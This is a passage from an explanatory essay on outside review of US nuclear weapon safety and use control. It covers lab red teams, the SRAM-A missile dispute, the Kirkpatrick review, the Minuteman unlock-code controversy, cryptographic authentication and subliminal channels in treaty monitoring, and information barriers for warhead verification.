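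The red team's members work for different laboratories from the people they criticize, although the same government agency funds all three laboratories. The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore, which both design nuclear explosives, may make them sharper critics of each other. It could also make them cautious, since each knows the other will review its work.

A laboratory head's report must concisely summarize and discuss the red team's findings and recommendations, even if he disagrees with them. He must send the report by December 1 to the responsible cabinet secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must pass it to the President "without change" by February 1, though they may add comments. The President has until March 15 to forward everything to Congress. If he does not, the officials who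 wrote the reports must brief the congressional defense committees by the end of March.

No cabinet secretary can soften a laboratory head's warning before the President sees it, which protects dissent better than most of the procedures inside the departments. But the red team lacks this protection, because the head of the laboratory it has criticized writes the summary.

The law also allows, but does not require, NNSA to set up a "dual validation team" of experts from a laboratory that does not have the lead for a warhead. The team must have access to all the surveillance and underground test data, and it does its own calculations and experiments. This is a deeper check than a red team provides, because the law requires a red team to challenge an assessment but not to redo the work.

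The assessments cover "safety, reliability, performance, or military effectiveness" but do not mention use control or security. The omission looks meaningful because in the preceding section, on managing the stockpile, Congress listed security as a goal alongside safety and reliability. It also listed reducing the risk that a hostile person or group will use a weapon.

A laboratory head could still discuss use control under one of the four headings, since a PAL that might jam in war affects reliability. But the law does not require him to say whether a thief could defeat a weapon's lock, so it does not require a red team to challenge him on that point. Even if Sandia's head addressed that question, the red team's outside members would come from Los Alamos and Livermore, while most of the specialists in these devices worked at Sandia.

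The public sees none of this because the reports must be "in classified form only". Another section of the law applies the same rule to any certification to the President about confidence in a weapon's safety or reliability. The requirement applies equally to a wiring diagram and to a summary saying only that the red team disagreed with the laboratory head, though the summary would probably reveal nothing useful to a thief.

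### The report to the President

The President also received another annual report that did cover use control. In 1970 the White House ordered a yearly report on the safety rules for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon reported first, and in July 1975 the National Security Council asked the civilian weapons agency, now part of the Department of Energy, to report annually on safety and security. The President's instructions, as Stevens summarizes them, did not provide for publication.

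Stevens saw a draft of the second civilian report, which mostly listed reviews and safety rules. He had 23 days to respond. He rewrote the executive summary to describe what the laboratories had done and added use control alongside safety and security. Headquarters used Sandia's text word for word but issued the report without showing the laboratory the final version.

For eight years from 1976, the two departments produced a combined report. Each wrote about its own operations, and staff officers in Washington drafted the executive summary, the only part meant to be joint. A laboratory with a complaint therefore had to get it past its own department's staff and then agree on wording with the military. Headquarters could drop the complaint at either point, and no rule like the later "without change" requirement protected it.

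A complaint in the report was not enough to secure funding. In 1980 Stevens was frustrated that the government had not funded a programme to improve the stockpile's safety, so he drafted comments on this for Morgan Sparks, Sandia's president, to make when signing the laboratory's contribution to the report for 1979. He also prepared Sparks's testimony to the congressional committees. That April, Sparks told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget did not include the requested money.

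Stevens came to value the work of preparing the report more than the report itself, because it made Sandia's technical managers think about safety, security and use control at least once a year. To strengthen the result, he proposed that the laboratories and both departments write a merged statement in presidential election years. The proposal got too little support, and a colonel at the Pentagon regarded the draft as a "big brother" approach.

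Stevens writes that by the mid-1990s he could sense Schwoebel's frustration at the annual report's "decreasing value" in telling senior officials about the state of the stockpile. Neither man's reasons are on record, but a document that several offices have to agree on tends to lose its bluntest statements. Stevens had called the report his "personal crusade" to involve Sandia's management. He judged it a failure, except that it had interested four managers.

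## What Congress and cleared outside reviewers could check

In 1989 Sandia's staff tried to get a warning about one missile into the annual report to the President. They met what Stevens calls "a wall of resistance" from junior staff officers at the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. Sandia had been raising the problem, the danger of an accidental fire, for about 15 years. The dispute was about safety rather than use control, but it left a fuller public record than any dispute over a use-control device of what happens when insiders are right, their own departments won't act, and cleared outsiders get involved.

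### The SRAM-A missile

The missile was the SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile that B-52, B-1B and FB-111 bombers carried. Its W69 warhead had the explosive power of about 170,000 tons of TNT, according to *Bombers' missiles ordered removed* (1990), an Associated Press story in Stars and Stripes. Some of the bombers were kept on ground alert, fuelled, armed and ready to fly within minutes. Sandia's engineers feared that a fire on one of them would set off the explosive in its warheads and scatter plutonium. They could not rule out a nuclear explosion either, because the W69 lacked the safety features Sandia had developed after its fire tests.

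In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote a letter recommending that the government modify or retire several older weapons, including the W69. The government mostly responded with more studies. Sandia kept giving briefings, and Stevens estimates that about 2,200 people had attended one by mid-1985, including some 800 from outside the laboratory. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Livermore's director told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that with a different wind the result could have been worse than Chernobyl, but missiles of that type stayed on alert.

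That year Sandia raised the problem through official channels again. Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia vice president who had arranged Gosler's briefing, wrote to Troy Wade, acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programmes, and got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, then went to the department's under secretary, who agreed that the problem was serious and that someone should have told both cabinet secretaries. He chose Wade to act on it. Wade exchanged letters with Robert Barker, who handled nuclear weapons for the Secretary of Defense, and Stevens describes the correspondence as evasive.

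In mid-1988 the Energy Department commissioned a review of how it managed weapon safety. Gordon Moe, a defense contractor executive and former Sandia engineer, led it. The SRAM-A became the review's main example of bad management, though it was not the original subject. Moe concluded that "attention to safety has waned" and that the risk of a nuclear weapon accident would remain unacceptably high until the issues Sandia had raised were settled. He briefed officials around Washington and later recalled that not much happened.

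Moe's group was less independent than it looked. Peurifoy was its technical adviser, and Stevens drafted topics for its discussions. The group did no experiments on the W69, and its evidence came largely from the engineers who had been complaining since 1974. That does not make Moe wrong, but he was presenting Sandia's case to people who had not listened to Sandia, rather than checking it.

Sandia's own managers were also cautious. In March 1989 Peurifoy had the laboratory's lawyers check whether Sandia had told the government about its concerns over the years, and they found that it had. That record would have protected Sandia after an accident, but it did not make an accident less likely. A few weeks later Welber signed another letter of concern, which his staff had drafted to the under secretary. To preserve good relations, he softened the wording and sent it to Wade instead, and again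 nobody answered.

The obstruction ended because of a chance visit by Senator John Glenn of Ohio, who was in New Mexico campaigning for a colleague and spent half a day at Sandia on April 26, 1989. After hearing Peurifoy's briefing, Glenn asked whether anyone had told James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy. Nobody had, so Glenn, who was about to travel with Watkins, said he would bring it up. Moe returned under a new contract to brief Watkins and Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, and insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's boss refused him the travel money, and Sandia's new president, Al Narath, wanted him at a staff meeting that day but eventually let him go.

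Unlike Sandia's staff, Watkins could insist that a safety report to President Bush include the laboratory directors' concerns. He did, and the President heard about the missile in January 1990, according to a Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times (1990). The Air Force changed its handling procedures but kept the missile on alert. A safer replacement was in development, but officials did not expect it to replace every SRAM-A before 1998.

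Meanwhile, a new interdepartmental safety committee, which Moe had recommended, ordered a special study. The Energy Department's member of the missile's safety study group had already filed a minority opinion that the system did not meet the standards. Barker, who co-chaired the committee, required the special study to estimate probabilities. The Energy Department had long held that such estimates would mean little because nobody could predict how burning weapon hardware would behave. The study came out in July 1990, and its estimates supported the minority opinion.

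### What forced the decision

By then Cheney had already acted. On May 23, 1990, the directors of the three weapons laboratories testified about nuclear safety in general to a Senate subcommittee and unanimously recommended taking the SRAM-A off alert bombers. The Roanoke Times story calls the testimony impromptu and reports that it seemed to surprise both departments. An Air Force spokesman replied that the SRAM-A was "a safe weapon system". The under secretary of energy thought the government was moving towards removal but wanted to wait for the study. Stevens recalls a May 25 Post article disclosing that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert.

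On June 8 Cheney ordered the Air Force to take the missiles off the alert bombers until the study was complete. His statement cited discussions with Watkins and the directors and "additional information", which he did not describe. Stars and Stripes reported that he also insisted the missile posed no safety hazard to the public, a claim that was hard to reconcile with the order.

Stevens credits stubborn people who knew how the system worked, a good deal of luck, and a leak to the press. The directors appear to have forced the decision, but he calls that idea "nonsensical". He had heard that the senators' questions caught the directors unprepared and that Narath later claimed to have been "blindsided".

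These accounts are easier to reconcile than Stevens suggests. The directors could force a decision by speaking even if they had not planned to, because Cheney would then have had to defend a missile that the heads of all three laboratories wanted off the aircraft. Stevens better explains why senators were interested enough to ask about the issue, but he had worked for both Moe and Peurifoy, and he concedes that the events can be interpreted in more than one way. The timing suggests that publicity mattered most, because the public could first read about the issue in May 1990. By then the engineering argument was 16 years old, Congress had heard an alarming account in closed session two years earlier, and the study was only weeks from completion.

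Congress's own reviewers arrived late. In June the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, appointed three physicists to evaluate weapon safety. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, which also included Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore who had also held a senior Pentagon post. Cheney made his order permanent on December 9, shortly before the panel published its report. Stevens suspects that the panel would have recommended this if Cheney had not already done it.

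The Drell panel's larger contribution was its 49-page report, which Stevens describes as the first broad account of the national safety process that was unclassified and easy for the public to get. The panel could publish because the danger was easy to explain without revealing secrets. Fire can set off explosives, and explosives can scatter plutonium. A panel that had found a way around a PAL could have said little more in public than that it was concerned. Testimony about a PAL would also have been much harder to give in an open hearing than the testimony that moved Cheney.

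Not all of the results lasted. In 1994 officials merged the special safety committee into another one, although Richard Hahn, an Energy Department member, objected in writing. He and Stevens thought the committee had split by department and that the Pentagon could outvote the Energy Department five to one. Moe's advocacy had apparently displeased the military customers his firm depended on, and he left for graduate school.

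None of these outsiders discovered the fault. Glenn asked who knew about it, which required access to the secret but no engineering. If Sandia had been wrong about the W69, or had kept quiet about it, he and Moe probably would not have noticed.

### The Kirkpatrick review

An advisory committee on nuclear "fail-safe and risk reduction" began work soon afterwards and looked directly at use control. Cheney chartered it at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it. The government has released only a heavily redacted version of the committee's 1992 final report. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that Nunn co-chairs, describes the readable parts.

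The committee had a much wider brief than Sandia's attackers, who had tested only hardware. It had to judge whether the whole command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out a valid order in time. It also had to consider whether to put coded control devices on nuclear weapons at sea, and whether to fit weapons with devices that could destroy them after launch. Five study groups contributed, including one that reviewed weapon systems, one that assessed the command system, and two that dealt with coded devices and remote destruction.

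According to NTI, the committee ensured its independence by hearing from authorities outside government, using red teams and taking account of dissent. These are good practices, but the summary does not identify the red teams, describe what they attempted or report what the dissenters thought. Outsiders therefore can't judge the red teams' work any better than they can judge the work of the contractors Sandia hired in 1963.

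The clearest result was on submarines. Pentagon documents from 1994 and 1995 refer to plans for adding coded control devices to ballistic missile submarines, and secondary sources indicate that the Navy finished installing them in 1996 or 1997. NTI regards this as compelling evidence that the Pentagon followed the recommendation. The change also implies that, in earlier decades, protection against a launch by a submarine's own crew rested mostly on procedure and on the number of people who had to cooperate. Insiders had known of that gap all along. How well the devices would resist a determined crew is still secret.

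Much less is known about the devices for destroying a weapon in flight. The study group considered them for land- and submarine-based missiles and for cruise missiles, and later for short-range attack missiles and bombs. It narrowed the options to five, publicly known only by labels such as "active destruct" and "bi-national". Such a device could stop a missile launched by mistake, but an enemy who learned how to trigger it could also use it to defeat a deliberate launch. There is little public evidence of what the government decided. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) still lists a system for destroying weapons after launch among the things the United States could install, which suggests that it has not installed one.

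Andreasen credits the committee with more than 50 steps against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use. He was well placed to know, having directed defense policy on the National Security Council staff from 1993 to 2001, when the government would have been carrying out many of them. But outsiders cannot list the steps or say how many were new hardware and how many were clearer paperwork. It is also unclear which ideas came from the committee, because at least four of its published measures also appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, when the committee was still at work, and NTI cannot tell which group influenced the other.

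### The review Congress ordered in 2021

Nearly thirty years later, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered another review, an independent examination of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, conducted "in a manner similar to" Kirkpatrick's. The Pentagon committed to the review in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. The reviewers also had to consider cyberattacks, which were barely a threat to nuclear systems in Kirkpatrick's time.

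The public has been told only that the review "was concluded in 2024 and briefed to Congress", as NTI reports in *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. NTI had worked with Congress to get the review ordered, so it had good reason to publicize the findings if it could. Its page offers the redacted 1992 report for download but no report from 2024.

NTI had not asked for much more. Its paper *The Fail-Safe Review* recommended that the review be independent, include experts from the private sector and the scientific community, and be directed by the President and overseen by Congress. The paper also called for an "appropriate classification level" but did not ask for an unclassified version. People who want such a review to be candid may reasonably decide that publication would make it less so. But without publication, voters cannot find out how good the reviewers thought the locks were.

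The secrecy also covers reports by the Pentagon's own auditors. In June 2025 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which concerns control of the forces after a nuclear attack. The public notice contains only the title, the date and a statement that there is no redacted version. The Kirkpatrick committee was fairly open by comparison.

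### The dispute over eight zeros

An outsider produced better evidence about the Minuteman, a silo-based intercontinental missile, than the official answer to Congress did. Bellovin had repeated the story that the missiles' unlock code was eight zeros. The best-known source of that story is Bruce Blair, who later founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. According to the National Park Service, Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a launch control officer responsible for ten Minuteman missiles and, as backup, for 40 more.

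After press reports revived the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. The military answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with documents. A launch control center had a panel with eight small wheels for entering a code. According to the unclassified technical manual in force in 1973, crews kept the wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That alone proves little, because a launch is not a normal condition. But the manual's wartime checklist had the crew turn the panel's switch to "enable" without entering a code first. The March 1978 edition added a step requiring the crew to insert an unlock code before turning the switch.

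The official explanation for the change is that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. It proposed to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so the command needed a technical substitute. Its declassified history for 1977, which Blair quotes, describes "removing the launch enable code" from the control centers and fitting new panels that would work only with a code sent from outside as part of the launch order.

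The denial and Blair's account may both be accurate in a narrow sense. The old manual mentions a "secure code" that the equipment supplied when a crew member turned the switch. The zeros may have been only the position of the wheels, while the code that reached the missile was a different one stored in the control center. In that case the Air Force could truthfully deny that eight zeros had ever enabled a missile, but it would still have misled Congress on the important question of whether crews needed a secret from higher authority. The 1977 history is strong evidence that crews did not need one, since there would have been no reason to remove a code that was not there. Blair also complains that the Air Force described the later procedure to Congress as the practice of the 1970s without mentioning the change.

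His evidence is weaker for the early years, because he served in the 1970s and relies on the absence of unlock codes from manuals going back to 1962. But he cites documents with dates and page numbers, so a reader who distrusts his politics can look them up.

A test of the hardware would not have caught any of this. To unlock a missile without authority, an attacker must either have the code or get past the equipment without it:

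P(unauthorized unlocking) = P(has the code) + P(lacks the code) × P(defeats the equipment without it)

Sandia's kind of adversary simulation addresses the last factor. That factor might have been the important one for a stranger who broke into a control center without knowing the procedure. For the crew, the first term was 1 and the second was 0, so the quality of the panel's engineering made no difference. An expert would have learned this by reading the crew's checklist rather than by examining the panel.

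The Air Force's unauthorized launch studies examined people and procedures, so its analysts may well have known and decided that the two-officer rule was enough. A plan to save on staff finally led to the change in the panels. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command now supply the codes for enabling and launching a Minuteman, so the people who would use the codes no longer choose them.

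The committee had the authority to demand the old checklists, the 1977 history and testimony from former crews. If it accepted only a written answer from the service under scrutiny, its access to secrets gave it no advantage over the public. Blair was still urging Congress to "set the record straight" more than a year later.

### What the public gets from a cleared panel

A cleared panel gives the public the judgment of people who have seen the evidence and have less at stake than the laboratory. This is useful because the public otherwise usually gets only a statement like the one in a 2008 Sandia leaflet, *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, that the stockpile "is characterized as safe and secure". The leaflet does not say who made that judgment or after what tests. It also acknowledges that limits on size and weight had prevented "perfect implementation" of the safety and security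 principles, and it argues for new spending.

How far a panel's verdict should move an outsider depends on what the panel would have said if things were bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that the public thinks a system is 80 percent likely to be sound. A panel would approve 95 percent of sound systems, but because it sees mainly what its hosts show it, it would also approve 60 percent of unsound ones. Approval then raises the probability that the system is sound to

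0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

while criticism lowers it to

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

Cleared reviewers tell the public far more when they object than when they approve. One unfavorable recommendation from the three laboratory directors changed a deployment, and a favorable one would have made no news. This is awkward for a government that wants a panel to reassure the public, as the United States did when it let outside cryptographers examine its secret Skipjack cipher. Keeping the verdict secret also does harm, because the public cannot tell an objection from an endorsement. Congress nevertheless added the secrecy rule for safety and reliability certifications to the U.S. Code in December 2025.

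People with better access than outsiders can also disagree. In December 2012 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, brought together current and retired weapons scientists, officials, independent government advisers and academics for an unclassified discussion. Their *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013) records that few participants worried much about accidents with existing warheads. They were more concerned about security and use control. Some thought it prudent to assume that a thief could use any stolen weapon to cause a nuclear explosion, while others thought PALs and arming sequences would make that difficult. An honest review panel's conclusion could therefore have depended on which group its members came from.

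An outsider would need the details of the test attacks to settle that argument, and a panel is not allowed to publish them. A citizen who trusts the panel's members may accept their conclusion anyway, but a foreign government would have to trust Americans whom the U.S. government had chosen and cleared. Anyone with a copy of the 1973 Minuteman manual can check how the code wheels were set, but skeptics have no similar document for checking whether the Navy's coded devices work.

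## Inspection equipment built for states that distrust each other

Sandia's engineers needed a foreign government to trust their equipment in the early 1970s, when they designed seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The stations would stand on Soviet soil and send their readings to the United States. Each government assumed that the other would use the equipment to cheat if it could, so neither would have accepted the other's assurance that its experts had tested it.

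### Messages that anyone can read and nobody can forge

The United States, as the monitor, needed to know that the Soviets had not altered the seismic readings or replaced them with old ones. The Soviets, as the host, needed to know that a sealed American box in Russian ground was sending only seismic data. Encrypting the readings would have met the American need but kept the Soviets from reading them. Simmons, who had run Sandia's attacks on coded locks in the 1960s, writes in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that this was apparently the first application to require authentication without secrecy.

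In 1972, when the public literature described only ciphers in which the sender and receiver share one key, Simmons and two co-workers found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short authenticator, a string of digits calculated from the entire message with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data at once, but they could not tell whether the authenticator concealed anything until the Americans gave them the key. They could then recalculate the authenticator and check whether it matched.

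To hide a message in the authenticator, the Americans would have had to find a key that turned the readings into that exact message. A Soviet forger would have had to solve the same kind of problem, so both governments relied on the strength of one cipher. The Americans could use a new key for each short block of data and release the old one about one satellite round trip later. Until each key was released, the Soviets still had to trust the Americans.

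Public-key cryptography removed the wait. It uses two keys, and someone who has the decryption key cannot feasibly work out the encryption key. The scheme then works as follows:

1. The Americans install a secret encryption key with the sensors at the bottom of a borehole, in a package that destroys the key if anyone tampers with it.
2. The package adds agreed identifying information to the readings, such as the station number, date and message number, and encrypts everything together.
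3. The Soviets, who have the decryption key, hold each message just long enough to decrypt it and check that it contains only what the two governments agreed.
4. The Americans decrypt the message as well, and accept it only if the identifying information is correct.

A forger without the encryption key can do little better than send a random string and hope that it decrypts into something acceptable. In an example from Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a message has 64 bits, of which 48 carry information and the last 16 must be zeroes. The chance that a random string passes is

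2^48 / 2^64 = 2^−16

or 1 in 65,536, and each additional bit of expected information halves it.

This would have satisfied the two governments but nobody else. The Americans knew the encryption key and could have invented a message that showed a Soviet test, so the Soviets could have dismissed real evidence as a forgery. Simmons proposed passing the data through three devices, one built by each government and one by an arbiter such as the United Nations. Each party would keep its encryption key secret and give everybody the matching decryption key. A forger would then need all three secret keys. Publishing their own key would not let the Soviets disown an incriminating message, because nobody could have forged the other two layers.

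Simmons had also considered a single device with one key to which every party contributed. The logic was sound, but he dropped the idea because of practical difficulties with trusting the equipment. Everyone else would have had to trust whoever built the device. With separate devices, according to his 1988 summary, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed". The Soviets would not have needed to know whether or how Sandia had tested its box.

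That summary calls the result a complete technical solution, but it assumes that the sensors themselves work and that any cheating involves the data. The cryptography could not have detected interference with the ground around a sensor. Later work kept the idea, within that limit. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at every critical station of the international monitoring network. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a later device, the "Red Box", that lets a host review and even redact sensor data without making the inspectors doubt the rest.

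### The hidden channel

Simmons also found a way for the monitor to cheat. In 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviets count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, and a Soviet-built cryptographic module would authenticate the answer. Experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was to help design the hardware. Simmons realized that the Soviet module could hide the missile's location in an apparently innocent reply.

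Some details of that retelling are doubtful, including the treaty terms and the missile involved, and its writer admits not understanding the exact attack. But Simmons himself described the general method clearly. Suppose every message has two valid encrypted versions that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever version he gets and finds exactly the agreed words. The receiver can also tell which version arrived, and so learns one extra bit. With 1,024 versions, the choice among them would carry ten bits, enough to identify one silo out of 1,000.

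Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In its basic form, it weakens the monitor's authentication, because the hidden message uses some of the bits that protect against forgery. If a message has 16 such bits and ten carry a secret, six remain, and a forger's chance of success rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64.

Digital signatures can avoid that cost. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer chooses a fresh random number r for each message m, calculates x from r, and finds the number y that satisfies

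m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

where u is the signer's secret key and p is a public prime number. The signature consists of x and y. Anyone can verify it with public information, but a receiver who also knows u can solve the equation for r. The signer can therefore use a secret message in place of the random number, and it can be as long as the open message. Simmons argued that an outsider could find it as hard to detect such a channel as to break the cryptography.

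Simmons's 1985 paper also used a second signature scheme, which the mathematician J. M. Pollard broke the week after the conference where Simmons presented the paper. Outsiders never scrutinized Sandia's secret locks in this way.

The National Security Agency's experts thought that Simmons's attack on the missile protocol worked in theory but would be easy to prevent, according to ScienceBlogs. Cryptographers later devised authentication systems that provably have no hidden channel. The United States never used the counting scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than to the flaw. Still, the attack showed that reading every message was not the complete safeguard it had seemed to be for the host. Signed reports from AI chips could have the same problem if the chip's maker controls a number that the owner cannot check.

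### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Unlike seismic readings, which contain nothing the host needs to hide, radiation measurements of a warhead can reveal the kind, amount and arrangement of its nuclear material. Inspectors who want to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads rather than dummies therefore need an information barrier. This equipment takes the measurement, keeps it inside and displays only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light.

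The host government needs to be sure that the device cannot leak secrets, either by design or when it malfunctions. The inspecting government needs to be sure that the light reflects a real measurement and that no hidden switch lets the host choose its color. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) calls the first task certification and the second authentication. The UK Government's *UK arms control verification programme* combines the two by requiring both parties to approve the equipment as meeting an agreed specification and being "incapable of acquiring sensitive information".

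These tasks conflict most sharply after a measurement. The inspector would like to take the device home and dismantle it, but the host cannot allow that because the device's memory may still contain details of the warhead. If the host keeps the device, the inspector cannot rule out a hidden switch that he missed beforehand. The host, in turn, has to worry that a device supplied by the inspector conceals a memory or transmitter.

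Designers have tried two kinds of measurement. One checks for attributes, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, defines as properties whose presence or absence can be determined "in a Yes or No fashion". The other compares the object with a template, a recorded measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Templates allow shorter measurements and simpler detectors, but someone has to store the recording, which is itself secret.

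### Los Alamos, August 2000

The best-known trial of attributes took place on August 16, 2000, when a Russian delegation visited Los Alamos to watch Americans measure the plutonium core of a real weapon. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the scientists confirmed the declared characteristics without releasing classified information. The equipment checked six attributes:

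- plutonium was present;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapon-grade material;
- there were at least 500 grams of it;
- it was not an oxide;
- it dated from before 1997;
- it was symmetrical, with no bank of detectors differing from the average by more than 15 percent.

The order of events addressed the Russians' likely suspicions. The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the results in full view, so the visitors could see that the detectors worked. They then switched to secure mode and measured the weapon component. Next the Russians chose one of the unclassified samples, and the Americans measured it again in secure mode to show that the barrier gave the same results as before. The Americans also showed that the system shut down when somebody tried to breach it. The visitors could examine the equipment closely only after the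 Americans had turned everything off.

This was stronger evidence than an assurance from the laboratory, because the Russians knew the correct answers for two of the objects. But a device could give correct results for known samples and a false one for the weapon if a hidden switch indicated which was being measured. The Americans had built the system and operated it in their own laboratory. One of their aims was to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such a system, though a visit is too short to do it. According to Kütt and Glaser, four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them.

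The thresholds were also broad. All American weapon cores that contain plutonium contain at least 500 grams of it, a fact the designers could use because it was unclassified. But a symmetrical lump of old weapon-grade plutonium metal would pass all six tests whether or not it came from a weapon. Tighter limits would catch more dummies but would also reveal more about the weapon's design.

Russian specialists helped develop such equipment under the Trilateral Initiative, a joint project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), which covers the project's information barriers, has co-authors from two American weapons laboratories, the agency and two Russian institutes. Scientists who have to agree on a specification can argue about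 each part before anyone builds it, which visitors to a finished machine cannot do.

### Britain and Norway change places

Britain and Norway went further with joint design from 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not legally show it a warhead design, and the Norwegians had no secret knowledge of their own to rely on. The two countries rehearsed inspections between invented states. In 2008 and 2009 Norway played the nuclear-armed "Torland", and Britain played the non-nuclear "Luvania", whose inspectors monitored the dismantlement of a mock weapon. In 2010 they swapped roles, and Britain hosted a visit as Torland. The swap gave each country some experience of the other's concerns, which was useful because a team that has only ever inspected may regard the host's restrictions as excuses.

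They also built two information barriers. The first recognized cobalt-60, a harmless choice compared with plutonium, and the second determined the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Kütt and Glaser report that the second consisted of custom modules with commercially available parts and a simple 8-bit processor, and that the partners published the circuit diagrams and software. Anyone could therefore look for faults in the design, which Sandia never allowed for a PAL.

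Publishing a design does not prove that the device used in an inspection matches it. Britain and Norway are also allies, and neither had much to gain by cheating in an exercise, so their work was probably a better test of whether two governments can agree on a design than of whether that design would withstand determined tampering.

### Old chips and simple circuits

By 2019, almost thirty years of research had produced no viable, widely accepted system, according to Kütt and Glaser, who blamed the electronics. Most earlier project teams had praised simplicity, but few achieved it. A couple of the devices used simple 8-bit chips, but most relied on far more complex processors, some with millions of transistors, which an inspector cannot check one by one. Some devices also ran commercial operating systems, including a version of Windows XP.

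Their prototype ran on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a large working copy. The chip's age also makes it easier to trust, because an engineer designing it in the 1970s could hardly have hidden a way to defeat warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned.

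Kütt and Glaser tested the computer with small radioactive sources. The reference object was cobalt-60, and the "fake" was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added. A detector recorded 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, and the program sorted them into twelve energy ranges. It then calculated

χ² = the sum, over the twelve ranges, of (measured count − template count)² / template count

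A large value means that the objects differ. In 150 measurements of each object, the two sets of values did not overlap.

A very old computer can do the job, but two rivals might not trust it. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so an inspector would need proof that a particular chip is old or that its circuit matches the original. Kütt and Glaser proposed X-ray microscopy for this. The program takes up only about 4,000 bytes, but James Gosler's colleagues at Sandia had failed to find a hidden routine in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines. The old computer also needed two new circuit cards, one with a commercial power supply.

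*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that uses no software. It was built from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them handle the raw signals that might contain secrets. A pulsed source fires neutrons through the object, and the lower-energy neutrons, which are slower, reach the detector later. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so fewer neutrons arrive at the corresponding times. The circuit counts neutrons only during time windows that the two sides have agreed on, and displays the total as a row of lights.

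In the trial, highly enriched uranium stood in for the real item and depleted uranium for the fake. The team took the count in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons and divided it by the count in a window where neither material absorbs them strongly. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard errors. The comparison used data from two days when the neutron source was steady. On another day, its output varied by more than 15 percent.

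Kowitt and colleagues did not test a fake with the right material but the wrong shape. They also acknowledge that somebody could substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping, and that they did not address how to authenticate the detector, cables or power supply. An inspector could check their circuit board much more thoroughly than a modern chip, but a cheating host would then tamper with the parts around the board. The simpler design is also less flexible, because changing the measurement means changing the hardware. Nobody could build an AI processor from 500 parts, though a small device that monitors one might be simpler.

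### Choosing one unit and dismantling the others

The inspector can learn more about the device he uses by dismantling others like it. The host supplies m units that are supposed to be identical. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the rest apart. If the host has doctored one unit, and dismantling always reveals the change, the cheating succeeds only if the inspector picks that unit for the measurement, a 1/m chance. Doctoring more units does not help, because the inspector would then dismantle at least one of them. The used unit can stay with the host, so the method avoids the most serious part of the conflict between authentication and certification.

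The result depends heavily on how good the inspector is at finding changes. Let d be the chance that he spots the change in a doctored unit, independently for each one, and let k be the number of units the host has doctored. Then

P(the inspector uses a doctored unit and finds nothing) = (k/m) × (1 − d)^(k − 1)

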